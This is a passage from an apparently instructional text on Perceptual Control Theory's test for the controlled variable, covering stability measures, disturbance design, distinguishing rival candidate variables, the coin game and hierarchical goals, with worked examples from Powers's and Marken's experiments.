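Passing this threshold shows that the opposition is real, but the system may be controlling a different variable. When a participant keeps the top and middle cursors of the *BYTE* display level with each other, the top cursor alone has an *S* of about −0.7. This value might be mistaken for chance in a one-minute run but not in a ten-minute one, so a longer run does not remove the need to compare candidate variables.

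Longer runs also give people more time to tire or change their minds. In the online game *The Test for the Controlled Variable*, the user moves one of three characters on purpose, and the computer works out which. The user can switch to another at any time. If the program used only the last few moments of data, it would often mistake accidental movements for intended ones, but if it used data from too far back, it would mix movements from before and after a switch.

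### Disturbances that are too fast or too strong

An *S* near zero can also mean that the disturbance changed too quickly for the system to counteract it. If the disturbance oscillates so quickly that the correction arrives half a cycle late, the two push the variable in the same direction and *S* becomes positive. An experimenter who gets a positive value should therefore try a slower disturbance before concluding that the feedback is positive.

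Parker and colleagues adjusted the speed for each person. Participants tried targets at five levels of difficulty, and the researchers used the hardest level at which the tracking error stayed below 3 percent of the target's range on three runs. For 13 of the 20 participants, this was the second-easiest level. The researchers wanted good tracking, but not a task so easy that everyone would do equally well. An easier level would be enough to find out whether someone controls a variable at all.

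Every system's output has a limit, which causes a different problem. If a handle can cancel at most 10 units of disturbance and the disturbance reaches 30, the cursor will end up 20 units off, however skilled the participant is. Control then looks weak when averaged over the whole run. Plotting the variable against the size of the disturbance gives a line that is nearly flat up to 10 units, the range in which the system has control, and then climbs steeply.

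### Finding the reference value

Before each run of his tracking experiments, Powers set the disturbance to zero and measured the reference value, which he defined as the position where the participant then held the cursor. He measured it even when the instructions seemed to specify it, because participants did not always put the cursor where he intended.

Outside the laboratory, nobody can switch off the disturbances, and the last of the nine steps simply takes the variable's present state as its reference value. This is accurate only when the loop gain is high. Suppose a system has a reference value of 20 and a gain of 4, and the variable would be at 0 if the system did nothing. The loop equations put the variable at 16, so the experimenter's estimate would be a fifth too low. Averaging over a long run would not help, because the error is always in the same direction. (A system whose output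 keeps changing until the error is gone does not have this bias.)

A better method is to push the variable in the same direction as the system does until the system stops acting. In the loop equations, the output is zero exactly when the disturbance alone brings the variable to its reference value, whatever the gain. In the example, the system would stop when the disturbance reached 20.

Powers recommends this method for natural situations and illustrates it with an animal that gets one food pellet for every *n* presses of a lever. Suppose the animal controls the rate at which food arrives, with a reference value of 6 pellets a minute. If each pellet takes 10 presses, the animal should press 60 times a minute. If the experimenter adds 2 free pellets a minute, pressing should fall to 40 times a minute, and at 6 free pellets it should stop. The animal would also not press at 10 free pellets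 a minute, so the experimenter has to find the lowest free rate at which pressing stops. An animal that finds pressing tiring might stop at a lower rate, which would make the estimate of the reference value too low.

Fitting a model is another way to estimate the reference value. Parker and colleagues told everyone to keep the cursor aligned with the target, which would make the reference value zero. But the fitted values differed between people and were consistent for each person (alpha = .92). Some participants may have preferred to hold the cursor slightly high or low, or may have seen it as aligned when it was not, as the performer in the rubber-band video apparently did.

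### Designing informative disturbances

In the field of system identification, engineers work out how an unknown system operates by disturbing it with carefully chosen inputs and recording its responses. Cipresso (2026), in *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations*, proposes studying people this way, using virtual reality to create the disturbances.

The proposal includes a score for how informative a set of disturbances is. The researcher lists the models that might explain the behavior and, for each pair, finds the disturbance that makes their predictions differ most. The set's score is the smallest of these differences. If it is zero, at least two models predict the same behavior under every available disturbance, so collecting more data under those disturbances cannot distinguish them. This would happen if two cursors always received the same disturbance and the handle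 moved them equally, because holding one still would also hold the other still.

Cipresso defines the score for models with adjustable parameters. If a parameter such as gain can take any value, two models can have gains so close that their predictions barely differ, so the score will normally be zero however good the disturbances are. The measure works better for a short list of distinct hypotheses, such as the candidate controlled variables an experimenter is choosing between.

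Cipresso also suggests adapting the disturbances to what the person does, so that the experiment concentrates on the most informative conditions. This could save time, but the stability factor's expected variance assumes that the disturbance and the output are independent. If the disturbance reacts to the handle's movements, it will be correlated with the output whether or not the person controls anything. An experimenter can avoid this by adapting the disturbance only between runs.

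The most informative kind of disturbance depends on what the experimenter wants to know. Cipresso favors disturbances that push people toward their limits, where differences between models show up. Under gentle disturbances, a good control system's gain and delay have little effect on its actions, so the experimenter can learn little from those actions about how the system works. But gentle disturbances are the best way to find out which variable it controls, because that variable is then the one that hardly moves. It makes sense to start with slow, moderate disturbances to identify the variable, then use faster and stronger ones to measure the gain and delay.

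The final check in Cipresso's framework exposes both the person and the fitted model to disturbances not used in the fitting. The model passes only if it stays close to the person's behavior under the worst of these disturbances, not just on average. If the person had memorized a repeating disturbance, a model could fit every recorded run and still fail this check when the pattern changed.

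## Telling apart variables that change together

A disturbance rarely affects only one variable. Pushing a statue changes its angle, the height of its head and the place where its weight presses on the base. A system that controls one of these will partly steady the others too, so several variables can look controlled at once. Powers pointed out that even his three-cursor display offers an unlimited number of variables to control, including rhythms of movement.

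### Two cursors kept level

If a participant in the *BYTE* experiment keeps two cursors level with each other, each one looks weakly controlled. For example, the middle cursor, *C*₂ = *D*₂ − *H*, and the bottom cursor, *C*₃ = *D*₃ + *H*, are level when *H* = (*D*₂ − *D*₃)/2.

If the two disturbances are independent and each has a standard deviation of 10, the handle's variance is (100 + 100)/4 = 50. Each cursor therefore has an expected variance of 100 + 50 = 150. Its observed variance is only 50, equal to the variance of the average of the two disturbances, which gives a stability factor *S* of about −0.7.

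The difference between the cursors is *D*₃ − *D*₂ + 2*H*, and its expected variance is 100 + 100 + 4 × 50 = 400. If the participant keeps the observed variance down to 4, *S* is 1 − √(400/4) = −9.

| Candidate | Expected variance | Observed variance | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle cursor | 150 | 50 | −0.7 |
| Bottom cursor | 150 | 50 | −0.7 |
| Average of the two | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Bottom minus middle | 400 | 4 | −9 |
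| Bottom minus 0.8 × middle | 326 | 5.2 | −6.9 |

The weak control of each cursor is a side effect of controlling the gap between them. Each cursor's position equals the average of the pair plus or minus half the gap. When the handle is still, the average and the half-gap each contribute 50 to the cursor's variance of 100. The participant removes nearly all of the half-gap's contribution, but the average's contribution remains because the handle moves the two cursors equally far in opposite directions.

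The last row of the table is more worrying, because nobody is controlling "bottom minus 0.8 times middle" but it scores −6.9, well within the range that Powers found for controlled cursors. An experimenter who tried this candidate first might accept it and stop testing.

Comparing candidates is therefore better than accepting the first one that passes. Marken (2014), in *Control of Size*, recommends searching for the definition of the variable that gives the highest stability. His formula for *S* is different: 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected variance, which approaches 1 when control is good. On that scale, the true candidate in the table scores 0.99 and the near miss 0.98, so close rivals are easier to tell apart with Powers's formula.

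### Finding a disturbance that separates them

When two candidates have similar scores, the experimenter needs a new disturbance that would change one but not the other. For example, adding 20 units to both *D*₂ and *D*₃ moves the middle and bottom cursors together, so they stay level. A participant who is keeping them level has no reason to move the handle, but one who is keeping the middle cursor in place has to move the handle by 20 units, which pushes the bottom cursor 40 units from where it started.

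The experimenter can then add 20 units to *D*₃ alone. A participant who is holding the middle cursor still should ignore this, while one who is keeping the cursors level should move the handle by −10, so that both cursors end up 10 units higher on the scale. Covering the bottom cursor also helps, because a participant can hold the middle cursor still without seeing the bottom one but cannot keep the two level.

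An online demonstration by Marken (2017), *Just Following Instructions*, applies the same idea to a variable that seems too simple to be confused with another. The participant uses a mouse to keep a colored disk at a constant size, about a quarter of an inch across, while the computer disturbs that size. Six gray disks surround the colored one. They stay the same size at first and later grow and shrink, which changes the colored disk's size relative to its surroundings but not its actual size.

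In Marken's results, the participant controlled the colored disk's size nearly three times as accurately when the gray disks stayed constant as when they varied. The participant made the colored disk larger as the gray disks grew and smaller as they shrank. Distraction could explain larger errors, but it would not make the errors follow the gray disks. Marken concludes that the participant was controlling a relationship between the disks. The participant may instead have been controlling an impression of the colored disk's size that the gray disks only partly affected. How much the colored disk followed the gray ones would indicate how strong their influence was.

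In *Control of Size*, the disturbance affects both candidates, but keeping each one constant requires different actions. The computer varies a rectangle's height, and the participant adjusts its width to keep its "size" equal to that of a circle. Size could mean area, *w* × *h*, or perimeter, 2(*w* + *h*). To keep the area constant, the participant must vary the width as 1/*h*, so a plot of width against height is a curve. To keep the perimeter constant, the participant must reduce the width by one unit for each unit the height increases, so the plot is a straight line.

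Area and perimeter are hard to separate when the rectangle is nearly square. Suppose a participant keeps the area at exactly 10,000 square pixels while the height varies from 80 to 120 pixels. The perimeter then looks well controlled too, because it stays between 400 and 410 pixels, when it would have ranged from 360 to 440 if the width had stayed at 100. The experimenter can separate the two candidates by starting from a long, thin rectangle. If it is 200 pixels wide and 50 high, each small change in height requires a change in width four times as large to preserve the area, but only an equal change to preserve the perimeter.

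### When the participant cannot cancel the disturbance

Sometimes the only disturbance that distinguishes two candidate variables is one the participant cannot oppose. Marken uses computer simulations in such cases, and demonstrated the method in 2014 on an ordinary tracking task.

A target moves up and down on a screen, and the participant uses a mouse to keep a cursor level with it. The cursor is a horizontal distance *s* from the target. Researchers usually assume that the participant controls the vertical distance between the two, *t* − *c*, where *t* and *c* are the heights of the target and the cursor. But the participant could be controlling the angle of an imaginary line between them, arctan((*t* − *c*)/*s*). The vertical distance and the angle are both zero when the cursor is level with the target, and each movement of the target disturbs both.

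Changing *s* affects the angle but not the vertical distance. The participant cannot undo a change in *s*, because the mouse moves the cursor only vertically. When the cursor is exactly level with the target, the angle is zero whatever the separation, so there is nothing to undo. The usual sign of control, a disturbance that fails to have its expected effect, is therefore missing.

The separation should still affect how well participants track if they are controlling the angle, but not if they are controlling the distance. If the cursor is 10 pixels too low, the angle is 2.3 degrees at a separation of 245 pixels but only 0.6 degrees at 980. Someone controlling the angle therefore has a smaller error to react to at the wider separation, which means a lower loop gain and worse tracking.

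Marken tested two participants, R.M. (his own initials) and M.T. After some practice, each did ten one-minute trials in random order, one with a slow target and one with a fast target at each of five separations from 0 to 980 pixels (20 cm). Two simulated control systems, one controlling distance and the other angle, then tracked the same targets at the same separations. Marken adjusted the gain and a slowing factor in each system to match the participants' performance as closely as possible. He measured performance by the logarithm of the variance ratio.

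Both participants tracked worse as the separation increased. The angle model got worse in the same way, while the distance model stayed about the same and improved slightly on R.M.'s trials. Averaged over the two participants, the squared correlation (*R*²) between human and model performance was .99 for the angle model and .51 for the distance model.

These numbers are good evidence against a distance model that ignores separation, but they don't rule out other alternatives to the angle. *R*² measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall in proportion, not whether they are equal, and the angle model tracked much better than the participants at every separation. *R*² also ignores direction, so a model that improves where people get worse can still have a fairly high value, and the .51 may overstate how well the distance model fits. With only five separations, almost any model that got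 steadily worse would have a high *R*².

### The distance model with four more parameters

Marken then tried to make the distance model fit. People might control distance but perceive it less precisely when the target and cursor are far apart. He gave the model a threshold, a band around zero within which it could not detect misalignment, and chose a suitable width for the band at each separation. With these four added parameters, the distance model matched the participants' performance well.

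He also improved the angle model by adding enough random noise to its output that it tracked as badly as a person. The noise was 3 percent of the output range at every separation, so this required one parameter. The two models then fit the performance scores equally well.

If the scores were the only data, the choice between the models would depend on simplicity. The distance model needs a separate number for each wider separation and does not explain why the band should widen. In the angle model, the decline follows from the geometry. Because the two models could produce the same scores with different movements, Marken also compared each model's cursor with the participant's throughout each trial.

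The angle model was closer at every separation, especially the wide ones. The threshold model tended to keep its cursor a constant distance from the target, since it did nothing until the misalignment left the band. The participants' cursors and the angle model's cursor wandered around the target. The difference between the models had *t* values of 3.37 for M.T. and 2.76 for R.M., with four degrees of freedom. Marken reports *p* values below .011 and .025, which seem to come from one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would give about .03 for M.T. and just above .05 for R.M.

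Marken concludes that the distance hypothesis "can be rejected", but he rejected only one version of it, which crudely models imprecise perception as a band with sharp edges. For small misalignments, the angle is nearly proportional to (*t* − *c*)/*s*, so a system that controlled distance with sensitivity inversely proportional to the separation would behave almost exactly like one that controlled the angle. The experiment shows that the same misalignment influences people less at wider separations. The angle is the simplest explanation that anyone has tested against these data.

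Changing the instructions might allow an ordinary test. Suppose the participant holds the cursor 100 pixels above the target, at a separation of 245 pixels, and tries to keep it looking the same relative to the target. The experimenter then slowly doubles the separation. A participant who was keeping the angle constant would have to raise the cursor to 200 pixels above the target, while one who was keeping the distance constant would leave it where it was.

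### Do PCT models succeed only by fitting parameters?

The threshold model illustrates a common complaint about PCT, that its models match behavior because researchers adjust them until they do. Marken himself considers the threshold model wrong, but it fit the performance scores once he could choose four more numbers. In *A Quick Review and Analysis of Perceptual Control Theory* (2016), the psychologist Andrew Wilson makes a broader version of the complaint. He accepts that behavior involves closed-loop control but calls PCT an "unconstrained model fitting exercise".

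The complaint is justified for *Error in Skilled Performance* (2003), which presents Marken's model of mistakes in writing prescriptions. Marken fitted the model's four adjustable speeds, one for each part of a prescription, to four error rates found in studies. Each speed mainly affects a different error rate, so the model could have matched almost any four rates. The fit shows that a control system could make errors at these rates, which was much of the paper's aim, but it is not evidence that prescribers work this way.

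Wilson's own example is a coordination task in which people turn two flags with their hands, either symmetrically or in opposite phase. At higher speeds, people turning them in opposite phase often slip into symmetry. Marken's model reproduces some of the results but, as Marken acknowledges, not this switch. Wilson argues that the model fails because it controls the wrong variables, and that PCT cannot suggest the right ones because it has no theory of what information a task makes available to perception.

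The failure counts against the charge that these models are unconstrained, since a model that could fit anything would have fit the switch too. But Wilson is right that the theory gives little help in choosing candidate variables. Marken replied in the comments that the equations constrain PCT severely and that it guides research by telling researchers to look for controlled variables. They still have to guess which variable is controlled, and a wrong guess can go unnoticed for a long time if nobody tries a disturbance that would expose it.

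In another of Marken's experiments, a new disturbance distinguished two models that had fit the data equally well. As in a reaction-time experiment, the color of a cursor signaled where the participant should put it. One model treated the color as a cause that triggered a mouse movement, and the other treated it as setting the reference value for the cursor's position. The models had the same number of free parameters, and each explained 91 percent of the variance in the mouse's position. After Marken added a hidden disturbance to the cursor, the best-fitting causal model explained 47 percent of the variance and the control model explained 87 percent.

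The tracking study by Parker and colleagues has a different defense against overfitting. Each parameter in their model has a meaning fixed in advance, and swapping the fitted values between people hardly worsened the fit. Most of the accuracy must therefore have come from the control loop itself and the demands of the task, which makes overfitting unlikely. However, a model that controlled a variable closely related to the distance might have done as well.

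### Learning from natural variation

Movement researchers compare candidate variables with a separate method, uncontrolled manifold analysis, which John Scholz and Gregor Schöner introduced in 1999. It requires no deliberate disturbances. The researcher records many repetitions of a movement and looks at how the joints vary between repetitions.

The method relies on redundancy, such as an arm's ability to put the hand in the same place with many different combinations of joint angles. For any candidate variable, the combinations that leave it unchanged form a set called the uncontrolled manifold. If the nervous system controls that variable, the joints should vary more within this set than in directions that change the variable. Researchers usually report the ratio of the first variance to the second, each divided by its number of dimensions. A ratio well above 1 counts as evidence of control.

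In the example of the level cursors, if the middle cursor's position is plotted against the bottom cursor's, all the points where they are level lie on a diagonal line. This line is the uncontrolled manifold for the difference between their positions. The variance is about 100 along the diagonal and 2 across it, a ratio of 50. For the hypothesis that the participant controls the middle cursor alone, the ratio is 1. The higher ratio correctly identifies the difference as the controlled variable, whereas *S* misleadingly suggests weak control of each cursor.

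*Coordinate Dependence of Variability Analysis* (Sternad, Park and colleagues, 2010) describes a study in which Scholz, Schöner and Mark Latash tested whether people shooting a pistol control the direction of the barrel or the arm's center of mass. The joints varied relatively more in ways that left the barrel's direction unchanged, so the barrel's direction was more likely to be the controlled variable.

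But Sternad and colleagues also found a serious problem with the ratio. It depends on how the researcher describes the joints. They simulated 500 attempts to point at a line with a two-jointed arm, scattering the hand equally in all directions around a point on the line. They measured the forearm's angle from a fixed axis in one analysis and from the upper arm in the other. Both descriptions are standard and contain the same information. The ratio was about 102 percent with the first and 227 percent with the second, so the same data showed either no control or clear control.

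The ratio for the cursors also depends on the units. If nobody touches the handle, the ratio for the difference between the cursors is 1. Recording the bottom cursor's position in units half as large doubles its numbers and raises the ratio to about 2.1. *S* avoids this problem because it compares a variable's variance with the same variable's expected variance, so any change of units cancels out.

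Uncontrolled manifold analysis also does not predict what would happen without control. If two cursors shared one disturbance, they would stay level even with nobody at the handle, and the ratio would be very large although nobody was controlling them. In the test, the experimenter would predict this from the disturbances and see no evidence of control. In a body, tendons and the mechanics of linked limbs can produce such patterns passively.

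In *Same geometry, different dynamics*, Mangalam and Stergiou (2026) make a related criticism. They simulated a three-jointed arm whose joints varied over time in different ways, including white noise, in which each moment is independent of the last, and pink noise, in which fluctuations persist. The usual ratio, averaged over time, did not distinguish white noise from pink, although measures of how each moment relates to the next did so easily. This was almost inevitable because they had matched the overall pattern of variation between the joints, and the ratio depends only on that pattern. Still, they show that many studies have inferred active control from the ratio without checking whether passive mechanics could explain it. They also warn that measuring the timing would not settle the question, since nobody has established which timing patterns indicate which kinds of control.

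Natural variation is useful when a researcher cannot safely or practically disturb the system, and it can suggest which candidate variables are worth testing. The researcher still needs deliberate disturbances to show that something opposes them.

### Rivals that no disturbance can separate

The test cannot tell two candidate variables apart if each one's value fixes the other's in every situation the experimenter can create. Sometimes this is only a limit of the available equipment. A fish that stays at one depth in a lake also stays at one water pressure, so pushing it up or down with a current will not show which it controls. In a sealed tank, an experimenter could raise the air pressure above the water and see whether the fish swims upward.

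In other cases the variables are linked mathematically, so no equipment can change one without changing the other. Suppose a system controls a quantity *x*, and let *f*(*x*) be anything that always rises when *x* rises, such as the same quantity in other units, its cube or (if it is positive) its logarithm. Every disturbance to *x* also disturbs *f*(*x*). A system that keeps *x* at *r* also keeps *f*(*x*) at *f*(*r*), and anything that prevents it from sensing one prevents it from sensing the other. The two may have slightly different values of *S*, because a curved *f* stretches some deviations more than others, but this difference does not show which one the system represents internally.

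Simulation cannot distinguish these variables either, as long as the reference value is constant. For any model that senses *x*, there is a model that senses *f*(*x*) and produces the same movements, because its output function can undo the effect of *f* on the error. In the simplest case, a change of scale, the perceptual signal and its reference both double and the output per unit of error halves, so the loop gain and the behavior stay the same.

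When the horizontal separation between the target and cursor is fixed and nonzero, each vertical distance corresponds to one angle. Marken could therefore have run thousands of trials at a separation of 245 pixels without learning whether people control the distance or the angle. He could compare the two only because he varied the separation, so that the same distance no longer always meant the same angle.

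## Testing for abstract and changing goals

Many goals involve change rather than holding something still. A drummer keeps a rhythm by moving, and a driver who wants to arrive at noon may change speed many times on the way. The test can still work if the experimenter can define what counts as the same rhythm or arrival time, and then disturb the rhythm or arrival time.

### Positions, rhythms and relations

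In the 1978 tracking experiments, participants held the cursor at a position they chose as accurately as they held it at the center. Powers then asked them to move the cursor in a slow rhythm and keep the same pattern throughout the run. They moved it up and down as they liked and told him when the screen showed the pattern they meant to keep. Until the disturbance began, the handle and the cursor moved identically, so an observer could have mistaken the rhythm for a habitual hand movement. After the disturbance began, the cursor kept its rhythm while the hand's movements became large and irregular.

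The stability factor *S* can mislead here, because a cursor that someone moves on purpose varies a lot even under perfect control. Suppose the rhythm and the disturbance each have a variance of 100. The handle has to produce the rhythm and cancel the disturbance, so its variance is 200. Adding the disturbance's 100 gives an expected cursor variance of 300. The observed variance is 100, so *S* is only about −0.7. The experimenter should instead measure how far the cursor strays from the rhythm. If the typical distance is 2 units, *S* for this deviation is about −6, which is as good as the value for a cursor held still.

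That calculation requires knowing exactly which pattern the person intends. Someone might keep the tempo but let the timing drift, until the cursor is up when the recorded pattern is down. Powers noted that the phase, amplitude and frequency could each be controlled or uncontrolled. He measured none of them and judged the plots by eye, which he considered good enough for a demonstration but not for serious work.

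The four-cursor display allowed more abstract goals. Powers asked people to keep some aspect of it constant other than the position of one cursor, without telling them which. Most were baffled at first, and some remained so until he gave them broad hints. Because the handle moves odd- and even-numbered cursors in opposite directions, a person can keep an odd-numbered cursor level with an even-numbered one, or a fixed distance above it. There are four such pairs. People can also keep any three cursors in a straight line or at a constant angle. Including the four single cursors, Powers counted 16 static possibilities.

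| Goal | What the experimenter disturbs | What still moves | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chosen position | The cursor | The handle | The cursor's position |
| A rhythm | The cursor | The handle and the cursor | The pattern of the cursor's movement |
| Cursors 1 and 4 level | Each cursor separately | The handle and both cursors | The difference in height |
| Cursors 1, 2 and 3 in line | Each cursor separately | The handle and all three cursors | The straightness of the line |

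A person can control only one of the 16 aspects at a time. At any moment, keeping cursors 1 and 4 level requires one handle position, and keeping cursor 2 still usually requires a different one. The display and the handle are the same whichever goal the person picks, so Powers argued that it must be the person who determines which aspect is controlled and at what value.

### The coin game

Some conditions have no obvious numerical scale. The coin game, from Powers's 1973 book, shows how to run the test on them with four coins and a table. Runkel (2003), in *Do it yourself*, gives the rules:

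1. The controller arranges the coins to satisfy some condition and secretly writes it down.
2. The experimenter moves one or more coins.
3. If the condition no longer holds, the controller must restore it, either by putting the coin back or by moving it somewhere else that satisfies the condition.
4. If the condition still holds, the controller says "no error" or simply waits.
5. The experimenter continues until certain of being able to make three moves that the controller will correct and three that the controller will leave alone.
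6. If the controller confirms this, the players compare their descriptions of the condition.

Suppose the controller lays four American coins in a row, in the order dime, penny, nickel, quarter. The experimenter guesses that the coins have to lie in a straight line.

| Experimenter's move | Prediction if the goal is a straight line | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Slides the penny up and to the right, past the quarter | Correction | Puts the penny back |
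| Slides the dime down and to the right, between the nickel and the quarter | Correction | Puts the dime back |
| Slides the quarter farther right along the row | No error | Says "no error" |
| Slides the nickel straight up | Correction | Says "no error" |

The guess passes three moves and fails on the fourth. Moving the penny and the dime broke the line, but it also changed the coins' order from left to right. The experimenter now guesses that the order matters. The controller corrects three swaps of neighboring coins and answers "no error" to three moves straight up or down. The experimenter writes "dime, penny, nickel, quarter", and the controller reveals "smallest to largest".

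These descriptions fit the same arrangements of the four coins, so no move can show which is right. Replacing the dime with a half-dollar, which is bigger than a quarter, would show whether size matters, because a controller who was ordering the coins by size would have to move it to the other end of the row. Runkel imagines a controller who has written "Large to small", an experimenter who calls the pattern "a string of drops of water", and an observer who tells them that they are doing the same thing whatever they call it. That is true of the four coins on the table, but the two descriptions might require different arrangements of five coins.

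The moves that the controller leaves alone are as informative as the corrections. An experimenter who believed that every coin had to stay where it was could correctly predict any number of corrections. Only a reply of "no error" to a move would disprove that belief.

The main concern with predicting the six final replies is that the experimenter chooses the moves, and may choose six for which a rival condition predicts the same replies. It is better to choose moves for which the remaining guesses predict different replies. Luck is a smaller concern, because someone tossing a coin would predict all six replies correctly in only one game out of 64 on average.

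### Following a change of mind

The controller in the coin game keeps the same condition throughout. *More Mind Readings* (Marken, 2001) reprints Marken's 1983 experiment on goals that change during a run. A participant saw a square above a diamond and used a joystick to move one of them back and forth in any way they liked. The joystick moved both symbols equally and in the same direction, but a separate slow random disturbance also moved each symbol. At random times during the ten-minute run, a tone signaled the participant to switch to the other symbol.

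The computer tested only the square. It continuously divided the expected variance of the square's position by the observed variance, using 240 samples at a time. As in Powers's formula, the expected variance included the joystick's effect, so a ratio of 1 meant no control. Marken took a ratio above 1.2 as a sign that the participant was moving the square on purpose.

This table gives the ratio just before the end of each period. In the control run, the person moved the joystick without looking at the screen.

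| Period | Symbol moved on purpose | Participant I.W. | Participant R.M. | Control run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Square | 1.43 | 1.86 | 0.94 |
| 2 | Diamond | 0.96 | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| 3 | Square | 1.20 | 2.01 | 0.95 |
| 4 | Diamond | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 5 | Square | 1.33 | 1.96 | 0.93 |
| 6 | Diamond | 1.13 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 7 | Square | 1.23 | 1.62 | 1.26 |

The ratio rises and falls with the instructions in all 14 periods, although I.W.'s third value only reaches the threshold. The ratio also passed the threshold once in the control run, when nobody was watching the square. Marken put the chance of such a false alarm at 5 percent, using a standard formula that assumes independent samples. Samples taken close together from a slow movement are not independent, so the true rate was probably higher.

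I.W.'s ratios are low because the participants were moving the symbol rather than holding it still. If someone moves the square perfectly along an intended path that is unrelated to the disturbance, the ratio is 1 plus twice the disturbance's variance divided by the path's variance. A ratio of 1.33 could therefore come from perfect control if the path's variance was six times the disturbance's. Larger disturbances would have made the purpose easier to detect.

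After each switch the ratio took time to change, because the 240 samples still included movements from before the tone. The computer also had no separate measure for the diamond. When the ratio for the square was low, Marken assumed that the participant had followed the instructions and was moving the diamond, but a participant who had stopped trying would also have produced a low ratio.

In Marken's later online game, *The Test for the Controlled Variable*, the user steers one of three characters to dodge a stream of donuts or take bites out of them, but the mouse moves all three characters at once. The computer correlates each character's movements with the disturbance to that character and picks the one with the lowest correlation as the one the user is steering. That character goes where the user wants it, so its movements correlate only weakly with its disturbance, even when it moves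 a lot. If the deliberate movements and the disturbances all have equal variance, the other two characters should have correlations of about .58.

The computer can work this out without knowing whether the user wants to dodge the donuts or eat them, so its answer doesn't show why the user is moving the character.

### Goals that serve other goals

PCT explains such cases with a hierarchy of control systems. Higher systems act by changing the reference signals of lower ones, and only the lowest systems act directly on the muscles. *The Control of Perception*, Powers's 1973 book, describes three levels of control in a person who uses a stick to make a spot track a target. An error in the spot's position relative to the target changes the reference for how the stick's position should feel, and an error in that feeling changes the references for muscle tension.

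Powers proposed nine levels in the book. The first five control signal intensity, sensations, configurations such as shapes, transitions such as movement, and sequences. He drew on anatomy for the lower levels but wrote that, from the fourth level up, he relied more on plausible definitions and examining his own experience. The details of the higher levels are therefore much less certain than the idea that one goal can be the means to another.

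Runkel demonstrates two levels with the knotted rubber bands. The controller moves the knot around the dot in a circle with a radius of about an inch, taking at least ten seconds per lap, while the experimenter keeps pulling on the other end. A pen in the controller's loop would draw a tangle, even though the knot travels in a circle. At each moment the controller defends a particular position of the knot, but that position keeps changing because holding it is only a means of moving the knot in a circle. The controller could use the same skill to write a name with the knot.

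Disturbing the lower goal in the ordinary way does not reveal the higher one. A driver who has 120 miles to cover in three hours might keep to 40 miles an hour. When a headwind slows the car, this driver presses harder on the pedal, but so would a driver who simply likes going at 40.

To tell the two goals apart, the experimenter has to make the old value of the lower variable useless or impossible while leaving the higher goal within reach. Suppose the car is stuck at a railroad crossing for 20 minutes after the first hour. With 80 miles and 100 minutes left, a driver who wants to arrive on time should speed up to 48 miles an hour, while one whose goal is the speed itself should go back to 40. Or suppose roadworks limit traffic to 30, but a shorter road, also limited to 30, would still get the car there on time. A driver who cares about the arrival time should take the shorter road and accept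 the lower speed.

Abandoning the lower goal isn't enough evidence of a higher one, since a driver might give up on 40 miles an hour out of frustration. The lower variable should change by about the amount needed to protect the higher one. In the rubber-band version, the experimenter can slide the paper with the dot on it. If the controller's goal were to keep the knot at one place above the table, the controller would leave it there, but Runkel expects the knot to follow the dot.

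A lower goal can also serve several higher ones. In the model that Powers described in *BYTE*, each lower system's reference signal combines signals from many higher systems. A driver who also wants to save fuel might speed up only to 44 and arrive about nine minutes late. An experimenter looking for a single higher goal would then find that the driver fully protects neither arrival time nor fuel use.

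### How fast people can control abstract goals

If higher perceptions are built from lower ones, they should take longer to form, and people should need longer to correct errors in them. Marken, Mansell and Khatib tested this in *Motor Control as the Control of Perception* (2013) with 16 undergraduates at the University of Manchester. The students watched a shape jump around four positions on a screen while its size kept changing. Depending on the trial, they had to keep the shape a circle rather than a square, keep it moving clockwise, or keep its sizes in the sequence small, medium, large.

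At random times the computer switched each of these features to its opposite, and pressing the mouse button restored it. The researchers measured the proportion of time the feature spent in its goal state. The response was always a single press, so differences in how hard the movements were could not explain differences between the tasks. Each student did all three tasks at four speeds, with frames lasting 50, 100, 200 or 450 milliseconds.

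Marken and colleagues left out two students who scored below the chance level of 50 percent on several trials. At the fastest speed, the other 14 controlled shape better than motion, and motion better than sequence. Control of motion improved when the frames lengthened from 50 to 100 milliseconds and again at 200. Control of sequence did not improve significantly until the frames lasted 450 milliseconds.

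The researchers present this as evidence against theories in which the brain controls behavior by computing commands to the muscles. They argue that such theories predict equal performance when the response is the same. But these theories can also allow that some changes are harder to notice. A viewer can see that a square is wrong from that frame alone, but has to compare a medium shape with the one before it. Marken and colleagues reply that a single new frame is enough to reveal any of the three changes, but this is true only if the viewer remembers the previous frames.

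The experiment also had only one task for each supposed level, and nobody had to control shape in order to control sequence, so it supports the predicted order of difficulty more than the hierarchy itself.

The result is still useful for the test because a student who was trying hard to maintain the sequence could look almost indifferent to it at 50 milliseconds a frame. An experimenter who suspects an abstract goal should therefore use slow disturbances, even if the person has reacted quickly to simpler ones.

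The proportion of time a variable is kept right is a convenient measure of control when the variable can only be right or wrong. In *Program Control*, an online demonstration by Marken, the user maintains either a sequence or a "program", PCT's term for a set of instructions with choice points. Marken counts a proportion above .8 as definite control. Whether passing such a threshold shows control depends on how often the display would be right if the user did nothing. In a task where disturbances were rare, a person could score .8 without touching the mouse.

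### Goals people pursue now and then

Participants in a laboratory can act on their goal at any moment, but people outside it often have to wait for an opportunity, as Runkel (1995) points out in *A stroll in the park or What is a sociologist to do*. His example is a person in a group conversation who wants George to pay attention to Barbara. The person can do nothing until Barbara speaks and George ignores her. Then the person might tell George to listen, invite Barbara to finish an interrupted point, or ask George what he thinks of her remark.

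The others in the group could easily misread this. They might think the person wants Barbara's approval, needs an ally in an argument with George, or hopes to start a quarrel for fun. Runkel adds that people may protect some goals by acts as different as caressing a cheek, buying a gun, going off alone in a canoe and watching a documentary about fossils, and he asks how a scientist is to know "where to be and when to look".

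The variety of means makes the check for systematic opposition to the disturbance less reliable. A computer can record a handle's position, but here the experimenter has to decide which remarks count as opposition. With enough freedom to decide afterward, they could find support for almost any goal, so they would need to list in advance the behavior they expect under each suspected goal. For example, if another guest got George to discuss Barbara's remarks, someone who only wanted George to listen should stop intervening, while someone seeking Barbara's approval might continue.

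Long gaps also make inaction hard to interpret, because a person who does nothing for a month may have dropped the goal or may have had no chance to pursue it. Runkel does not expect sociologists to overcome these problems by tracking each person's goals. He suggests that they record what people do after declaring a common goal, and what results. Such records can be useful even though they don't show what any individual is controlling.

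The test would also take far longer. A one-minute cursor run contains about 24 independent values of the disturbance, which is already a small sample. If something threatens a goal once a week, collecting 24 disturbances takes almost six months, and the person has to keep the same goal throughout.

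## What the test has found in people and animals

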